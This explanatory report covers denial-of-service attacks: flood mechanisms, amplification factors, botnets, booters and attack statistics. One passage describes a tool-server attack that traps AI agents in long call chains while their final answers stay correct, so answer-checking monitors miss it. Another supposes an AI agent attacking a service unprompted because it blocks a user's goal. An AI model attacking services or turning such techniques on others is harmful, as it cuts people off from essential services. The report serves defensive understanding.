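# Denial-of-service attacks by AI systems on essential online services

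## How denial-of-service attacks work

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack is an attempt to make an online service unavailable to its users by exhausting its resources or crashing its systems. The target can be a single website, a bank's payment system, a government portal or an internet provider's whole network. If the traffic comes from many machines at once, the attack is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Using many machines lets the attacker send more traffic than one machine could. It also makes the attack harder to stop, since blocking one machine doesn't stop the others.

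A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable but does not by itself steal or destroy data. CISA's *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the FBI, describes both forms by their aim of disrupting the availability of a system or network. *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006), a memo for the Internet Architecture Board, likewise concentrates on attacks that involve no break-in at the victim's machines. The distinction is not absolute, since an attacker can flood a service and break into it in the same week, and e-mail may bounce while the servers that should direct it are unreachable. But customers of a flooded bank still have their money, even though they cannot pay with it. Loss of availability alone can be harmful when an online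 service is essential, meaning that its loss soon harms public safety, payments, health care, communication or government.

Ordinary programs have carried out these attacks since the 1990s, so automation is not new. The newer question is what capable AI systems would add, particularly AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. The answer depends on which parts of an attack are hard, and these differ considerably by mechanism.

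### Servers, packets and protocols

A server is a computer, or a program on one, that answers requests from other computers. When someone opens a bank's website, their browser sends a request to a web server, which often has to query a database before it can reply. The data travels in packets, blocks that rarely exceed 1,500 bytes. Each packet has a header with the addresses of its sender and receiver. Routers, the machines that connect networks, forward a packet by the receiver's address, so it can still arrive if the sender's address is false.

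Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. Engineers measure it in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A megabit is a million bits, a gigabit is a thousand megabits, and a terabit is a thousand gigabits.

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) sets up a connection before any data flows, through an exchange of three short messages called the handshake. From then on, the receiver confirms what arrives, and the sender resends what was lost and slows down when losses mount. The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) skips these steps, which saves time and suits live audio and short queries. A program sends a packet, and the program at the other end replies to whatever sender address the packet carries.

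Many of those short questions go to the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns a website's name into the numerical address that routers use. Handley and Rescorla point out that a site is effectively unreachable if its DNS servers can't be reached, even if nothing is wrong with the site itself. A service can therefore fail because of a problem with DNS servers that its owner does not run.

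### One exhausted resource is enough

A service fails when demand on any one resource exceeds its capacity. A server with idle processors is still unreachable if the network link to it is full. Handley and Rescorla name memory, processor time, disk space, the number of running processes and the number of simultaneous connections as resources an attacker can use up. Processor time is available again as soon as the attack stops, but a full disk stays full until someone clears it, so the outage can outlast the attack.

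Google, in a chapter on designing systems that withstand these attacks, describes the ideal attack as one that focuses all its power on a single constrained resource. Because that resource varies, no single number measures how dangerous an attack is. Network-layer attacks send floods of packets that fill links or overload network equipment, and engineers measure them in bits or packets per second. Application-layer attacks send floods of requests that look legitimate and make the service do a lot of computation, so engineers count requests per second. Cloudflare (2026), which filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web, calls an attack hyper-volumetric if it exceeds 1 terabit, 1 billion packets or 1 million requests per second.

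A site can be overloaded without being attacked, as when a ticket sale or breaking news brings more visitors than it can serve. Handley and Rescorla hold that a sufficiently subtle attack is in principle indistinguishable from such a crowd. They add that subtle attacks usually take more resources to launch than crude ones, so defense is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to use more resources.

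### Filling the link

The simplest attack sends more data toward the victim than the victim's link can carry. Packets queue at the router in front of the link, the queue overflows, and the router discards what does not fit. Suppose a link carries 10 gigabits per second, legitimate users send 2, and an attacker sends 98. The router receives 100 and can pass on only 10, so if it discards packets at random, it drops about 90% of the users' traffic along with 90% of the attacker's.

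In practice, users fare worse than that because their TCP connections treat the losses as a sign of congestion and slow down, while the attacker's packets keep coming at full speed. This is why Handley and Rescorla specify traffic without congestion control in their account of the simplest attack on a link. They also describe side effects. Routers exchange messages about which paths are open, and if the flood causes enough of those messages to be lost, neighboring routers may treat the path as gone. Operators may also lose remote access to the router they need to adjust.

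A faster server doesn't help, because packets are lost before they reach it. An upstream operator with a larger link has to filter out the attack traffic, which engineers call mitigation.

Cloudflare, which sells protection against denial-of-service attacks, gives rough figures for how much traffic an attack needs. It says 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website, 100 gigabits per second can take most unprotected data centers offline, and more than 1 terabit per second strains even major internet infrastructure. A flood of 100 megabits per second would fill only a tenth of a 1-gigabit link, so the lowest figure must assume either a smaller connection or a server that runs out of another resource first.

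### Exhausting packet processing and connection tables

The first resource to run short is often the capacity to process packets. A router or server has to read each packet's header, look up where the packet belongs and decide what to do with it, whatever its size. A 10-gigabit Ethernet link can deliver about 800,000 full-size packets per second or nearly 15 million of the smallest size, so the same number of bits can require about eighteen times as many decisions. *DDoS attack categorization*, an overview from the Information Sciences Institute, sorts floods by the resource they use up: many large packets use up bandwidth, many small packets (or packets that need special treatment, such as authentication) use up processing, and packets that force the receiver to create new records use up memory.

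Handley and Rescorla explain that many overloaded systems do less useful work as traffic rises, rather than continuing at their maximum rate and ignoring the excess. Each arriving packet interrupts the processor, and past a certain load the processor spends so long taking in packets that it has little time left for the program that should answer them. This state is called livelock.

The best-known attack on memory is the SYN flood. A SYN is the first of the three handshake messages and requests a connection. When the server receives one, it adds an entry to a table of half-open connections, sends back the second message and waits for the third, which the attacker never sends. Each entry stays in the table until it expires. If new entries arrive faster than old ones expire, the table fills and the server rejects connection requests from other users.

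Filling the table takes little traffic. If the table holds N entries and the server keeps each for T seconds, false requests fill it once they arrive faster than N/T per second. For example, a hypothetical table of 60,000 entries, each held for 60 seconds, has a threshold of 1,000 requests per second. At 40 bytes each, that is about a third of a megabit per second, far too little to congest the link. A server that stores nothing until the handshake is complete has no table to fill. Handley and Rescorla recommend designs of this kind, the best known being SYN cookies. A large enough flood can still overwhelm such a server, but the attacker then has to generate that much traffic.

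Firewalls, which screen a network's traffic, often keep a table of connections too. When that table is full, most firewalls cut off everything behind them, so the firewall itself can be the part that fails in an attack.

### Exhausting the application

An application-layer attack exhausts a service's capacity to process requests, rather than its network link or connection table. The service fails when requests per second × work per request exceeds the amount of work it can do per second. An attacker can increase either factor.

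An attacker can overload a server with fewer requests if each request takes more work. Suppose that a server uses 10 milliseconds of processor time to send a stored page and 2 seconds to search a large archive. One search then takes as much processor time as 200 page views, and a server with 16 processor cores can complete at most 8 searches per second. Nine people could overload it by each starting one search every second. All the requests would be well-formed, and a filter that looks for abnormal traffic volumes would not detect them.

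Some software runs quickly on average but very slowly on particular inputs. A common example is the hash table, which files records into many small buckets so that a program can find any of them in about one step. This works only if the records are spread evenly. An attacker who can predict which bucket each record will go into can send data that all falls into one, so that each lookup has to search through the whole pile. Filing 100,000 records takes on the order of 100,000 steps if they are well spread, but about 5 billion if they all go into one bucket and each new record is compared with every earlier one. Handley and Rescorla describe this attack against firewalls, where lookup time goes from constant to proportional to the number of connections the attacker can open.

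Attackers can also exploit limits meant to protect a service. If a login system locks an account after a few wrong passwords, anyone who knows a user's name can lock that user out. A small site whose hosting contract caps daily traffic can go offline when an attacker uses up the allowance. If the contract bills by use instead, the site stays up, but the owner has to pay for the attack traffic.

AI services face the same problem, and a single request can take a lot of computation because a language model has to compute every word fragment, or token, that it produces. Earlier research on overloading them mostly used queries that provoke very long answers, but operators can contain the damage by limiting the length of each answer. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets around this limit by targeting agents, which call outside tools, read what they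 return and then decide on the next step. If each answer is limited to M tokens, a chain of n calls can produce up to n × M tokens.

In this set-up, a maliciously altered tool server triggers the attack, and the user's request is innocent. The server answers each call by prompting another lengthy one and returns the real result only at the end. Across six language models and 464 test queries, the average query often used more than 60,000 tokens. The largest increase was 658-fold (57,255 tokens instead of 87, for Mistral Large) and the smallest about 66-fold. Agents still finished their tasks nearly as often as before. With Llama 3.3 on one set of queries, 96.2 percent of attacked runs both fell into the long chain and ended in a correct answer, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1 percent. This makes the attack hard to notice, since a monitor that checks final answers finds them correct.

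The multipliers are large partly because the baseline is tiny, and Zhou and colleagues ran everything in a simulator on one machine with eight graphics processors, not against a live service. Their measurements show that the shortage would appear in the cache where the processors hold running conversations. The attack raised peak use of this cache to between 35 and 74 percent, which leaves less room for other users. An operator who limits the number of calls per task limits n and therefore the damage. The AI system in this experiment is the victim, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether an AI system can attack others.

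### Crashing the software

Some attacks need almost no traffic. If a program has a flaw that makes it stop when it receives a certain input, a single message can disable it as effectively as a flood. The classic case is the "ping of death", which became widely known in 1996. A ping is a small message that asks a computer whether it is reachable. Many popular operating systems of the time crashed when they received a single ping in fragments that, once reassembled, exceeded 65,535 bytes, the largest packet the internet protocol allows.

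Handley and Rescorla treat attacks that exploit software flaws as serious but not as an architectural problem, because programmers can repair the flaw and the attack then stops working. They note that this requires someone to be able to update the software. Many embedded devices never receive an update. Floods can't be repaired in the same way, because every link has finite capacity.

Denial-of-service attacks that exploit a software flaw need little bandwidth, but the attacker must know of a flaw that the defenders have not yet fixed, and such knowledge is scarce. AI models' skill at finding software flaws therefore matters more directly for these attacks than for other kinds of denial of service.

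### Botnets

Some attacks need a large volume of traffic, and one source of it is a botnet, a set of compromised devices that one operator controls. Malicious software infects computers, home routers, cameras and other connected equipment, usually through known flaws or passwords that nobody changed. When the operator gives the order, all the infected devices send traffic to the same victim. They keep working normally, and their owners seldom notice.

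Each device in a large attack needs to send only a little traffic. The largest attack publicly disclosed by January 2026 peaked at 31.4 terabits per second. If the traffic was spread evenly, each device sent 31.4 megabits per second if there were 1 million of them, or just under 8 if there were 4 million. Both are ordinary upload speeds for a home connection, so no single device does anything its internet provider would find remarkable, and to the victim each is one sender among millions. The hard part for the operator is gaining and keeping control of the devices, since sending the traffic takes only a command.

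Devices in a botnet can use their true addresses or practice source spoofing, which means sending packets with a false sender address. Spoofing hides where a flood comes from, and in a SYN flood it also directs the server's replies to machines that never requested a connection.

### Reflection and amplification

Spoofing also opens up a second source of volume, one that needs no infected devices at all. The attacker sends requests to ordinary public servers and puts the victim's address in the sender field. The servers reply to the victim. This is reflection, and it works over UDP because, as CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks* explains, UDP does not check source addresses. If the reply is larger than the request, the servers multiply the attacker's traffic as well as redirecting it, which is amplification:

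traffic at the victim = spoofed request traffic × amplification factor

With an amplification factor of 30, an attacker who sends 1 gigabit per second causes 30 gigabits per second to reach the target. *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks* (Thomas, Clayton and Beresford, 2017) reports that, in practice, attackers produce flows of many tens of gigabits per second from 1 gigabit per second of sending capacity, which it describes as cheap and easy to arrange.

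*Amplification Hell* (Rossow, 2014) defined the bandwidth amplification factor as the number of payload bytes a server sends to the victim divided by the number of payload bytes in the request, where payload means a packet's content without its headers. Rossow examined 14 UDP protocols, including those used by basic internet services, file-sharing networks, online games and botnets. For each protocol, he identified the exchange with the greatest imbalance, located servers that answered it and recorded the average size of their replies. The average amplification factors ranged from 3.8 to 556.9. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks, had the highest average because many time servers would answer a very short query with a long list of recent clients, a feature meant for debugging. For the 10% of time servers with the largest replies, the factor was 4,670.

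Later work allows a partial check. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) reports factors from attacks by commercial attack services. In *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025), Hu, Yang and colleagues measured servers that use IPv6, the newer and much larger system of internet addresses.

| Service | Rossow: average | Rossow: highest tenth | *Stress Testing the Booters*: average | Hu and colleagues: average, headers included |
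|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP (clock setting) | 556.9 | 4,670 | 603 | 665 |
| CharGen (old test service) | 358.8 | not given | 63 | not measured |
| DNS, open resolvers | 28.7 | 64.1 | 30 | 32.5 |
| SSDP (device discovery) | 30.8 | 75.9 | 26 | not measured |

The figures for DNS and SSDP agree closely. The sixfold gap for CharGen is probably because Rossow's sample had only 34 CharGen servers, and a few that sent large replies raised the average. The average reply was 358.8 bytes, but the most common size was 74 bytes.

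The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues counted packet headers, as did the survey *Amplification and DRDoS Attack Defense* (2015), which notes that Rossow's definition differs by counting only payload. The choice matters most when requests are tiny. Rossow reports that the short NTP query carries 8 bytes of payload and that a server can answer with up to 100 packets of 440 bytes each, so the factor by payload is 44,000 / 8 = 5,500. But every packet in his measurements also carries 28 bytes of IP and UDP headers, which also use bandwidth. Including them reduces the factor to 46,800 / 36 = 1,300. Rossow's statement that an attacker needs only 0.02 percent of the bandwidth that reaches the victim is therefore correct for payload but too low for the total traffic the attacker has to send. The formula holds as long as both sides count the same bytes.

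Hu and colleagues also chose effective amplifiers for their test to limit the disturbance to real networks, so their averages should not be treated as typical of all servers. The most extreme amplifiers they found, eleven years after Rossow's warning, were a set of time servers that multiplied traffic by 4,267, headers included. That was about six times what they found in most cases.

Tables of amplification factors soon go out of date. CISA began its public list in 2014 with Rossow's figures and added to it as attackers found new protocols. It added the directory protocol CLDAP (56 to 70) in 2017. In 2018 it added Memcached, a program that speeds up websites by holding data in memory, with far higher factors of 10,000 to 51,000. The device-discovery protocol WS-Discovery (10 to 500) followed in 2019. Repairs to servers can also make a protocol less useful to attackers. A measurement study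 that Thomas and colleagues cite found that NTP attack traffic rose fast and then fell after February 2014, possibly because administrators had reconfigured their servers.

Besides the amplification factor, Rossow notes that the number of usable servers and their combined bandwidth limit an attack of this type, since the replies have to leave over the servers' own links. That limit was high in 2013, when he estimated that there were 7.8 million open DNS resolvers and 1.5 million usable time servers. The attacker also needs a network that lets out packets with false sender addresses, which network operators can block by filtering.

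TCP gives attackers much less amplification. When a server receives a spoofed connection request, it sends its handshake reply to the victim, and that reply is no larger than the request. There are minor exceptions: Handley and Rescorla describe servers that repeat an unanswered handshake reply several times, and Hu and colleagues cite work on filtering devices inside networks that return large amounts of data without any handshake.

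Reflection and direct floods are easily confused in published statistics. Cloudflare writes that attacks shifted from botnet floods to reflection and amplification in the first half of 2026. It supports this mainly with DNS floods, which grew from 25.7 to 40.0 percent of network-layer attacks between the first and second quarters. But Cloudflare defines a DNS flood as a botnet sending queries directly to the victim's DNS servers, which involves no reflection. The nearly sevenfold growth it reports in CLDAP floods is better evidence for the shift, because attackers do use that protocol for reflection.

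### Booters

Most people who order a denial-of-service attack know little about these techniques. They use a booter, a website that sells attacks and requires no skill from the customer, who only pays and names a victim. According to Thomas and colleagues, the website then passes the order to servers that send spoofed requests to reflectors. The operators usually rent these servers, though they could use compromised machines. *Stress Testing the Booters* explains that amplification saves operators money because the rented servers' bandwidth is one of the few costs that a booter incurs for every attack, and a high amplification factor reduces the bandwidth needed.

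Thomas and colleagues ran decoy reflectors for 1,010 days and recorded attackers' attempts to use them. They found that booters dominated their data and that the customers were mainly players of online games attacking other players. They also describe earlier research, including an analysis of one booter's leaked database, which showed around 900 attacks a day, with many customers buying a dozen or so attacks of ten minutes or less. In other earlier research, interviews with booter operators found young men who regarded the business as easy money. A booter that can disconnect a rival player can also be used against more important targets.

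Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, are the baseline for estimating what AI would add. A person with no technical knowledge could already buy a working attack for very little money years before the first useful chatbot.

### What it means for an AI to mount an attack

The claim that an AI could mount a denial-of-service attack can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

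A person may get advice or code from an AI model and then carry out the attack alone, supplying the machines and making the decisions. The important measure in this case is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than without it. Uplift from advice is probably small for someone who would otherwise hire a booter, since the booter already removes the need for skill. It could be larger for someone who wants to build a botnet or find an input that crashes a particular program, because fewer people have the knowledge those tasks require.

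A person may instead give an AI agent the aim of an attack and leave the steps to it, which reduces the labor required as well as the knowledge. An agent that can work unattended for hours, observe how the victim responds and change its approach would let one person run several operations at a time. Whether this leads to more attacks depends on what limits their number. Agents would ease a shortage of skilled attention, but they would ease a shortage of controlled devices or bandwidth only to the extent that they can acquire these too.

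A language model that writes 100 tokens per second produces only a few kilobits of text per second, about a ten-billionth of the 31.4-terabit flood. However capable it is, a model running in a data center would have to produce a flood the way a human attacker does, by commanding other people's machines, renting capacity, or abusing reflectors from a network that permits spoofing. Attacks that exploit software flaws or worst-case inputs do not have this limit, because they rely on well-chosen messages rather than volume.

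Finally, an AI system may attack a service without being told to, for instance if the service interferes with a goal the user gave the system. Uplift, which compares a human attacker's results with and without AI help, is the wrong measure here because there is no human attacker. Such an attack requires both the ability to carry it out and a tendency to choose it, and a test in which a researcher instructs a model to attack measures only the ability.

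An unprompted attack also differs from an accident. An agent that fetches pages too fast, or a thousand agents that all consult the same small site, can exhaust a server without any intent to disrupt it. In 2006, Handley and Rescorla listed misconfigured bots among the causes of overload. The server's logs may look the same in both cases, so calling such an event an attack requires evidence from the AI system's side, such as its instructions and a record of its actions.

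## Traffic measurements: the size and number of attacks

Most public figures on denial-of-service attacks come from companies that filter attack traffic, and these companies mainly publicize the largest attacks. Academic researchers also count attacks, but their instruments mostly detect smaller ones. Neither group sees every attack, and they often disagree about whether attacks are becoming more common.

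### Record attacks

Distributed attacks first made the news around 2000, according to *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024), which compares company and academic data. The table lists selected peaks since 2013 in gigabits per second (Gbps) or terabits per second (Tbps). Many of the later figures come from Cloudflare's quarterly reports, including *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) and *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* (Cloudflare, 2026).

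| Date | Peak | Type or source of traffic | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | about 300 Gbps | Reflection off open DNS resolvers | Cloudflare |
| September 2016 | about 1 Tbps | Mirai botnet (cameras, video recorders) | OVH, a French hosting company |
| February 2018 | 1.35 Tbps | Reflection off Memcached servers | GitHub, a site for sharing software |
| November 2021 | 3.47 Tbps | UDP reflection | Microsoft |
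| August 2023 | 398 million requests per second | HTTP/2 weakness | Google |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 201 million requests per second | HTTP/2 weakness | Cloudflare |
| October 2024 | 3.8 Tbps | Compromised routers, recorders and servers | Cloudflare |
| Late 2024 | 5.6 Tbps | Variant of Mirai | Cloudflare |
| First quarter of 2025 | 4.8 billion packets per second | Not given | Cloudflare |
| May 2025 | 7.3 Tbps | Mostly UDP floods | Cloudflare |
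| September 2025 | 11.5 Tbps | Compromised devices and cloud servers | Cloudflare |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 29.7 Tbps; also 14.1 billion packets per second | Aisuru botnet | Yoachimik and Pacheco, for Cloudflare |
| November 2025 | 31.4 Tbps, for 35 seconds | Aisuru-Kimwolf botnet | Cloudflare |

Mirai spread by trying factory-set passwords on connected devices. Its code became public in 2016, and other attackers have adapted it since. Yoachimik and Pacheco attribute almost 2 percent of network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2025 to variants of Mirai. The attacks of 2023 exploited a weakness in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The weakness let each attacking machine open and cancel requests very quickly.

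The record for the largest attack in bits per second grew 5.6-fold between 2016 and late 2024, then another 5.6-fold over about the next year. The record in requests per second has not jumped in the same way. In December 2025 Cloudflare measured an attack of 205 million requests per second, slightly above its own 2023 peak but about half of Google's 2023 peak.

The record of 31.4 Tbps appears to have stood through September 2026, since Cloudflare (2026) announced no larger attack in its report on the third quarter. The highest claim for 2026 from another company is a peak of 18.4 Tbps in March, reported in *海外CDN服务商Yewsafe发布《2026年Q1全球DDoS攻击态势报告》* (2026), a promotional article for the filtering company Yewsafe. That figure may be unreliable, because the article gives two different counts of attacks above 1 Tbps in the same quarter (947 and 347) and three different packet rates for the record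 attack.

Press reports also disagree on the date of the record attack. Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* puts it on December 19, 2025, the day the same botnet began a longer campaign. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) puts it in November. November is more likely, because Cloudflare writes that the campaign began weeks after the record attack.

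A record also depends on who receives the traffic and whether they publish the measurement. A victim with a 10-gigabit link can measure at most 10 gigabits per second of incoming traffic, so only a very large network can measure a terabit flood in full. Cloudflare describes its peaks as the largest that any company had publicly disclosed at the time, so larger undisclosed attacks may have occurred.

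### The ordinary attack

Cloudflare counted 47.1 million attacks in 2025, an average of 5,376 per hour. Of these, 34.4 million were network-layer attacks, about three times the 11.4 million in 2024. About 13.5 million of the 34.4 million belonged to a single 18-day campaign early in the year against Cloudflare itself and customers whose networks it protects. Cloudflare's filters handled the campaign automatically, and the company discovered it only while preparing a quarterly report. If the whole campaign is counted as one attack, which would be reasonable, network-layer attacks grew by about 83 percent instead of tripling.

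The number of attacks kept rising in 2026. Cloudflare recorded 23.2 million network-layer attacks in the first half of the year and 18.2 million in the third quarter, about three times as many as in the third quarter of 2025. The nine-month total of 41.4 million already exceeds the network-layer total for all of 2025. It cannot be compared with the figure of 47.1 million, which includes attacks over HTTP, the protocol for web pages. In its 2026 reports, Cloudflare gives HTTP attack traffic in requests (29.64 trillion in the first half and 14.4 trillion in the third quarter) rather than as a number of attacks.

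Nearly all of these attacks are small and short. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare found that 98 percent of network-layer attacks stayed under 1 Gbps and 96 percent ended in under 10 minutes. In the first half of the year, 96.62 percent stayed under 500 Mbps and 90.60 percent ended in under 10 minutes. HTTP attacks tend to last longer. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that 71 percent of them ended within 10 minutes in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 89 percent of network-layer attacks. Cloudflare regards large numbers of short, small attacks as typical of booters.

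Independent researchers found much the same a decade earlier. *Millions of Targets Under Attack* (Jonker, King and colleagues, 2017) covers 20.9 million attacks between March 2015 and February 2017. Floods with random false ("spoofed") sender addresses lasted a median of 7.6 minutes, and reflection attacks a median of 4.3 minutes. The means were 48 and 18 minutes because a few attacks lasted for hours. About 70 percent of the spoofed floods peaked at an estimated 512 packets per second or less, which is only about 6 megabits per second even with full-size packets.

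A small share of attacks can account for much of the traffic. Cloudflare filtered 272.6 petabytes (272.6 million gigabytes) of network-layer attack traffic in the third quarter of 2026. That averages 15 gigabytes per attack, equivalent to two minutes at 1 Gbps, although nearly all attacks stayed below that rate. Mirai variants accounted for 57.23 petabytes in August, about 21 percent of the quarter's total. Cloudflare gives the share as 46.5 percent, which is too high for August's Mirai traffic and presumably covers Mirai traffic in all three months.

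### Why records are a poor guide to typical harm

Attacks of record size are extremely rare. In the third quarter of 2026, after police had dismantled four large botnets, Cloudflare counted 251 network-layer attacks above 1 Tbps, or about one in 72,500. Even among very large attacks, the peaks are unusual. The 902 hyper-volumetric attacks in the botnet campaign of December 2025 averaged 4 Tbps, a sixth of the campaign's maximum of 24 Tbps.

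The record attack was also brief, lasting 35 seconds. If it had stayed at 31.4 Tbps throughout, it would have delivered about 137 terabytes, or 0.05 percent of what Cloudflare filtered in the third quarter of 2026. The longest Mirai attack of that quarter lasted 49.7 hours.

An attack's effect depends as much on the victim's capacity and protection as on the traffic. A flood of 200 megabits per second would take a town's website offline if the site had a 100-megabit connection and no filtering, but it would be too small for any list of record attacks. Cloudflare, which says its network has 500 Tbps of capacity, filtered the 31.4 Tbps attack automatically.

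An attack's duration can also be a misleading measure of its harm. Cloudflare warns that a burst of less than a minute can disrupt routing and cause failures that take hours or days to repair fully. This is plausible because connections and routers need time to recover, but Cloudflare sells always-on protection and gives no figures on how often it happens.

Record attack sizes are more informative about what the best-equipped attackers can do to shared networks. Yoachimik and Pacheco cite reporting by Krebs on Security that Aisuru's traffic disrupted US internet connections just by passing through providers' networks.

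### Botnet size and hijacked cloud servers

Cloudflare estimates that Aisuru-Kimwolf has 1 to 4 million infected devices, mostly Android televisions. The Hacker News reports more than 2 million Android devices. The operators often reached these devices through residential proxy networks, services that route their customers' traffic through home internet connections. Qrator, another filtering company, has published a botnet estimate of 13.5 million devices.

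Estimates can diverge this widely because outsiders have no list of the devices in the botnet. A company that counts the addresses sending attack traffic over several weeks may count one television many times, since many home connections change address. It may also miss devices that share a router's address or that the operator has not yet used.

Published attack sizes provide a rough check on Cloudflare's estimate of Aisuru's size. According to Techzine, Microsoft attributed a 15.72 Tbps attack from 500,000 addresses to Aisuru. That is 31.4 megabits per second from each address, and at the same rate a 31.4 Tbps attack would need about a million addresses. This matches the bottom of Cloudflare's range, but the botnet could be larger because Yoachimik and Pacheco write that distributors rent out "chunks" of it, so one attack may not use every device.

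Attackers also use servers in commercial data centers, which can send far more traffic than a television can. One server sending 1 Gbps sends as much as 100 home devices sending 10 Mbps each. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Cloudflare traced most attacks to IP addresses of cloud companies, including DigitalOcean, Microsoft, Tencent, Oracle and Hetzner. The rest of the ten largest sources were telecommunications companies, mainly in the Asia-Pacific region.

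Cloudflare links this pattern to how easily customers can set up virtual machines, which are rented portions of a physical server. An attacker can hijack someone else's virtual machine or rent one under a false name, and the traffic looks the same either way. The ranking therefore does not show how many of these servers were hijacked, and data from a single quarter can't show how fast the practice is growing.

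### How companies and researchers count attacks

A mitigation company counts attacks in traffic on its way to its customers, so it can measure the volume directly and compare it with each customer's usual traffic. Which attacks it observes depends on who its customers are. Hiesgen and colleagues obtained counts from Netscout, which receives anonymized statistics from more than 500 internet providers and 1,500 other enterprises. They also used counts from Akamai's Prolexic service, whose customers must own a block of addresses that Akamai can reroute through its own network. A European internet exchange, a place where networks pass traffic to one another, supplied a further count, which covered only attacks for which a customer had asked the exchange to discard the traffic.

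Academic researchers rarely have access to such traffic, so they infer attacks from side effects. One method uses honeypots, decoy reflectors like those of Thomas and colleagues. The spoofed requests that reach a honeypot reveal the victim's address but not the attacker's. Jonker and colleagues' honeypots replied only to sources that sent fewer than three packets per minute, to avoid contributing to attacks. A honeypot records an attack only if the attacker chooses it, and it can't show the attack's full size because researchers don't know how many real amplifiers took part.

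The other method uses a network telescope, a large block of internet addresses with almost no computers behind them. When an attacker floods a victim with packets that carry random false sender addresses, the victim's replies scatter across the whole internet, and some arrive at the telescope. Jonker and colleagues used a telescope that covered about 1/256 of all addresses in IPv4, the older address system. They could therefore estimate the size of a flood:

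packets per second at the victim = packets per second at the telescope × 256

The formula works if the false addresses are uniformly random and the victim answers every packet. An overloaded victim sends fewer replies, so the estimate may be too low for the most damaging attacks.

A telescope does not detect reflection attacks, because the false sender address is always the victim's. Neither method detects a botnet whose devices send traffic directly from their true addresses. Jonker and colleagues discarded telescope events shorter than 60 seconds to exclude weak signals, so they would not have counted a 35-second flood like the record attack of November 2025, even if its sender addresses had been random.

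### Where the measurements disagree

Jonker and colleagues found 12.47 million attacks on 2.45 million addresses with their network telescope and 8.43 million attacks on 4.18 million addresses with their honeypots. The two sets shared 282,000 addresses, about 4 percent of all the addresses attacked in either set. Attackers hit 137,000 of these shared addresses with both kinds of attack at the same time.

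Hiesgen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with ten data sets from 2019 to mid-2023. They defined a target as an address under attack on a particular day and found 28.5 million targets across two telescopes and two honeypot networks. Only 0.55 percent of these targets appeared in the records of all four. Some of this disagreement would remain even if every instrument worked perfectly, because telescopes and honeypots detect different attacks.

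Comparing the two honeypot networks, Hopscotch and AmpPot, is more informative because both detect reflection attacks. Each recorded about 48 percent of all targets, but only slightly more than half of each network's targets also appeared in the other's data. A telescope's size affects how many targets it records. The larger telescope recorded 87 percent of the smaller one's targets, while the smaller recorded only 14 percent of the larger one's.

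Counts of attacks can differ even when counts of targets are similar. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against booters, used records from the same two honeypot networks for July 2021 to June 2023. The records contain 4.6 million attacks from Hopscotch and 9.8 million from AmpPot. Part of the gap may come from rules about where one attack ends and the next begins. AmpPot's original rule separates traffic by the sender's port number, a label for the program behind a packet, which could split one attack into several. Two other differences should make AmpPot's count lower. Its original rule closes an attack after 60 minutes without packets, whereas Hopscotch waits 15, and it requires 100 packets before it counts an attack, whereas Hopscotch requires only 5. Hiesgen and colleagues cite earlier work in which different definitions changed the set of targets by 15 to 45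 percent.

The data sets also differ in the trends they show. Over the whole period, four of the five data sets on direct attacks, which send packets straight to the victim, showed an increase, while Akamai's showed a slight decline. All five data sets on reflection attacks rose in 2020 and fell in 2021, but diverged afterwards. Correlations between the data sets' weekly counts of reflection attacks were only 0.17 to 0.59, where 1 would mean two series always rose and fell together. The broad shift from reflection toward direct attacks in those years is therefore better supported than any single company's growth rate.

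Hiesgen and colleagues then asked companies to compare the academic list of targets with their own records, which few earlier studies had been able to do. The four academic instruments together had recorded 23 percent of the targets in the part of Netscout's data used for the comparison and 33 percent of Akamai's, so they had missed most of the attacks that these companies handled. Netscout's data in turn included only 2 to 6 percent of each instrument's targets, partly because it left out alerts below medium severity.

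Attackers may deliberately avoid the instruments that measure attacks. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) notes that the addresses of the largest research telescope, at the University of California San Diego, are widely known in the research community. For contrast, the study includes a new Dutch telescope whose addresses are less exposed. Hiesgen and colleagues list deliberate avoidance among several possible reasons telescopes disagree, but do not measure how common it is.

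### What company counts cannot show

Each company counts only attacks on its own customers. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Netscout recorded 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare recorded 23.2 million network-layer attacks in the same months. Both numbers could be right, but adding them would count some attacks twice, and neither company's customers are a random sample of the internet. A company also tends to filter more attacks as it gains customers, even if attackers are no more active.

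Companies also define attacks differently and rarely explain their definitions. Hiesgen and colleagues, a group that includes employees of Netscout and Akamai, examined 24 reports from 22 companies, mostly about 2022. Even in the most detailed reports, companies did not clearly explain how they had identified attacks. Most companies reported growth in attacks, but F5 reported a 9.7 percent decline and the network operator Arelion a "dramatic" reduction. Hiesgen and colleagues conclude that the main purpose of such reports is to promote protection against attacks, and that some companies select figures to make the problem look worse. They also note that a rise of 500 percent can amount to very few attacks if the starting number was small.

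Definitions can vary even within one company's reports. Cloudflare defined hyper-volumetric attacks for the first half of 2026 by bits, packets or requests, but its third-quarter report used only the 1 Tbps threshold for network-layer attacks. That report also gives a 208 percent rise for small, short attacks in its summary but for all network-layer attacks in its main text. The discrepancy matters little here because almost all the attacks were small, but it would matter for a company with a different mix of attacks.

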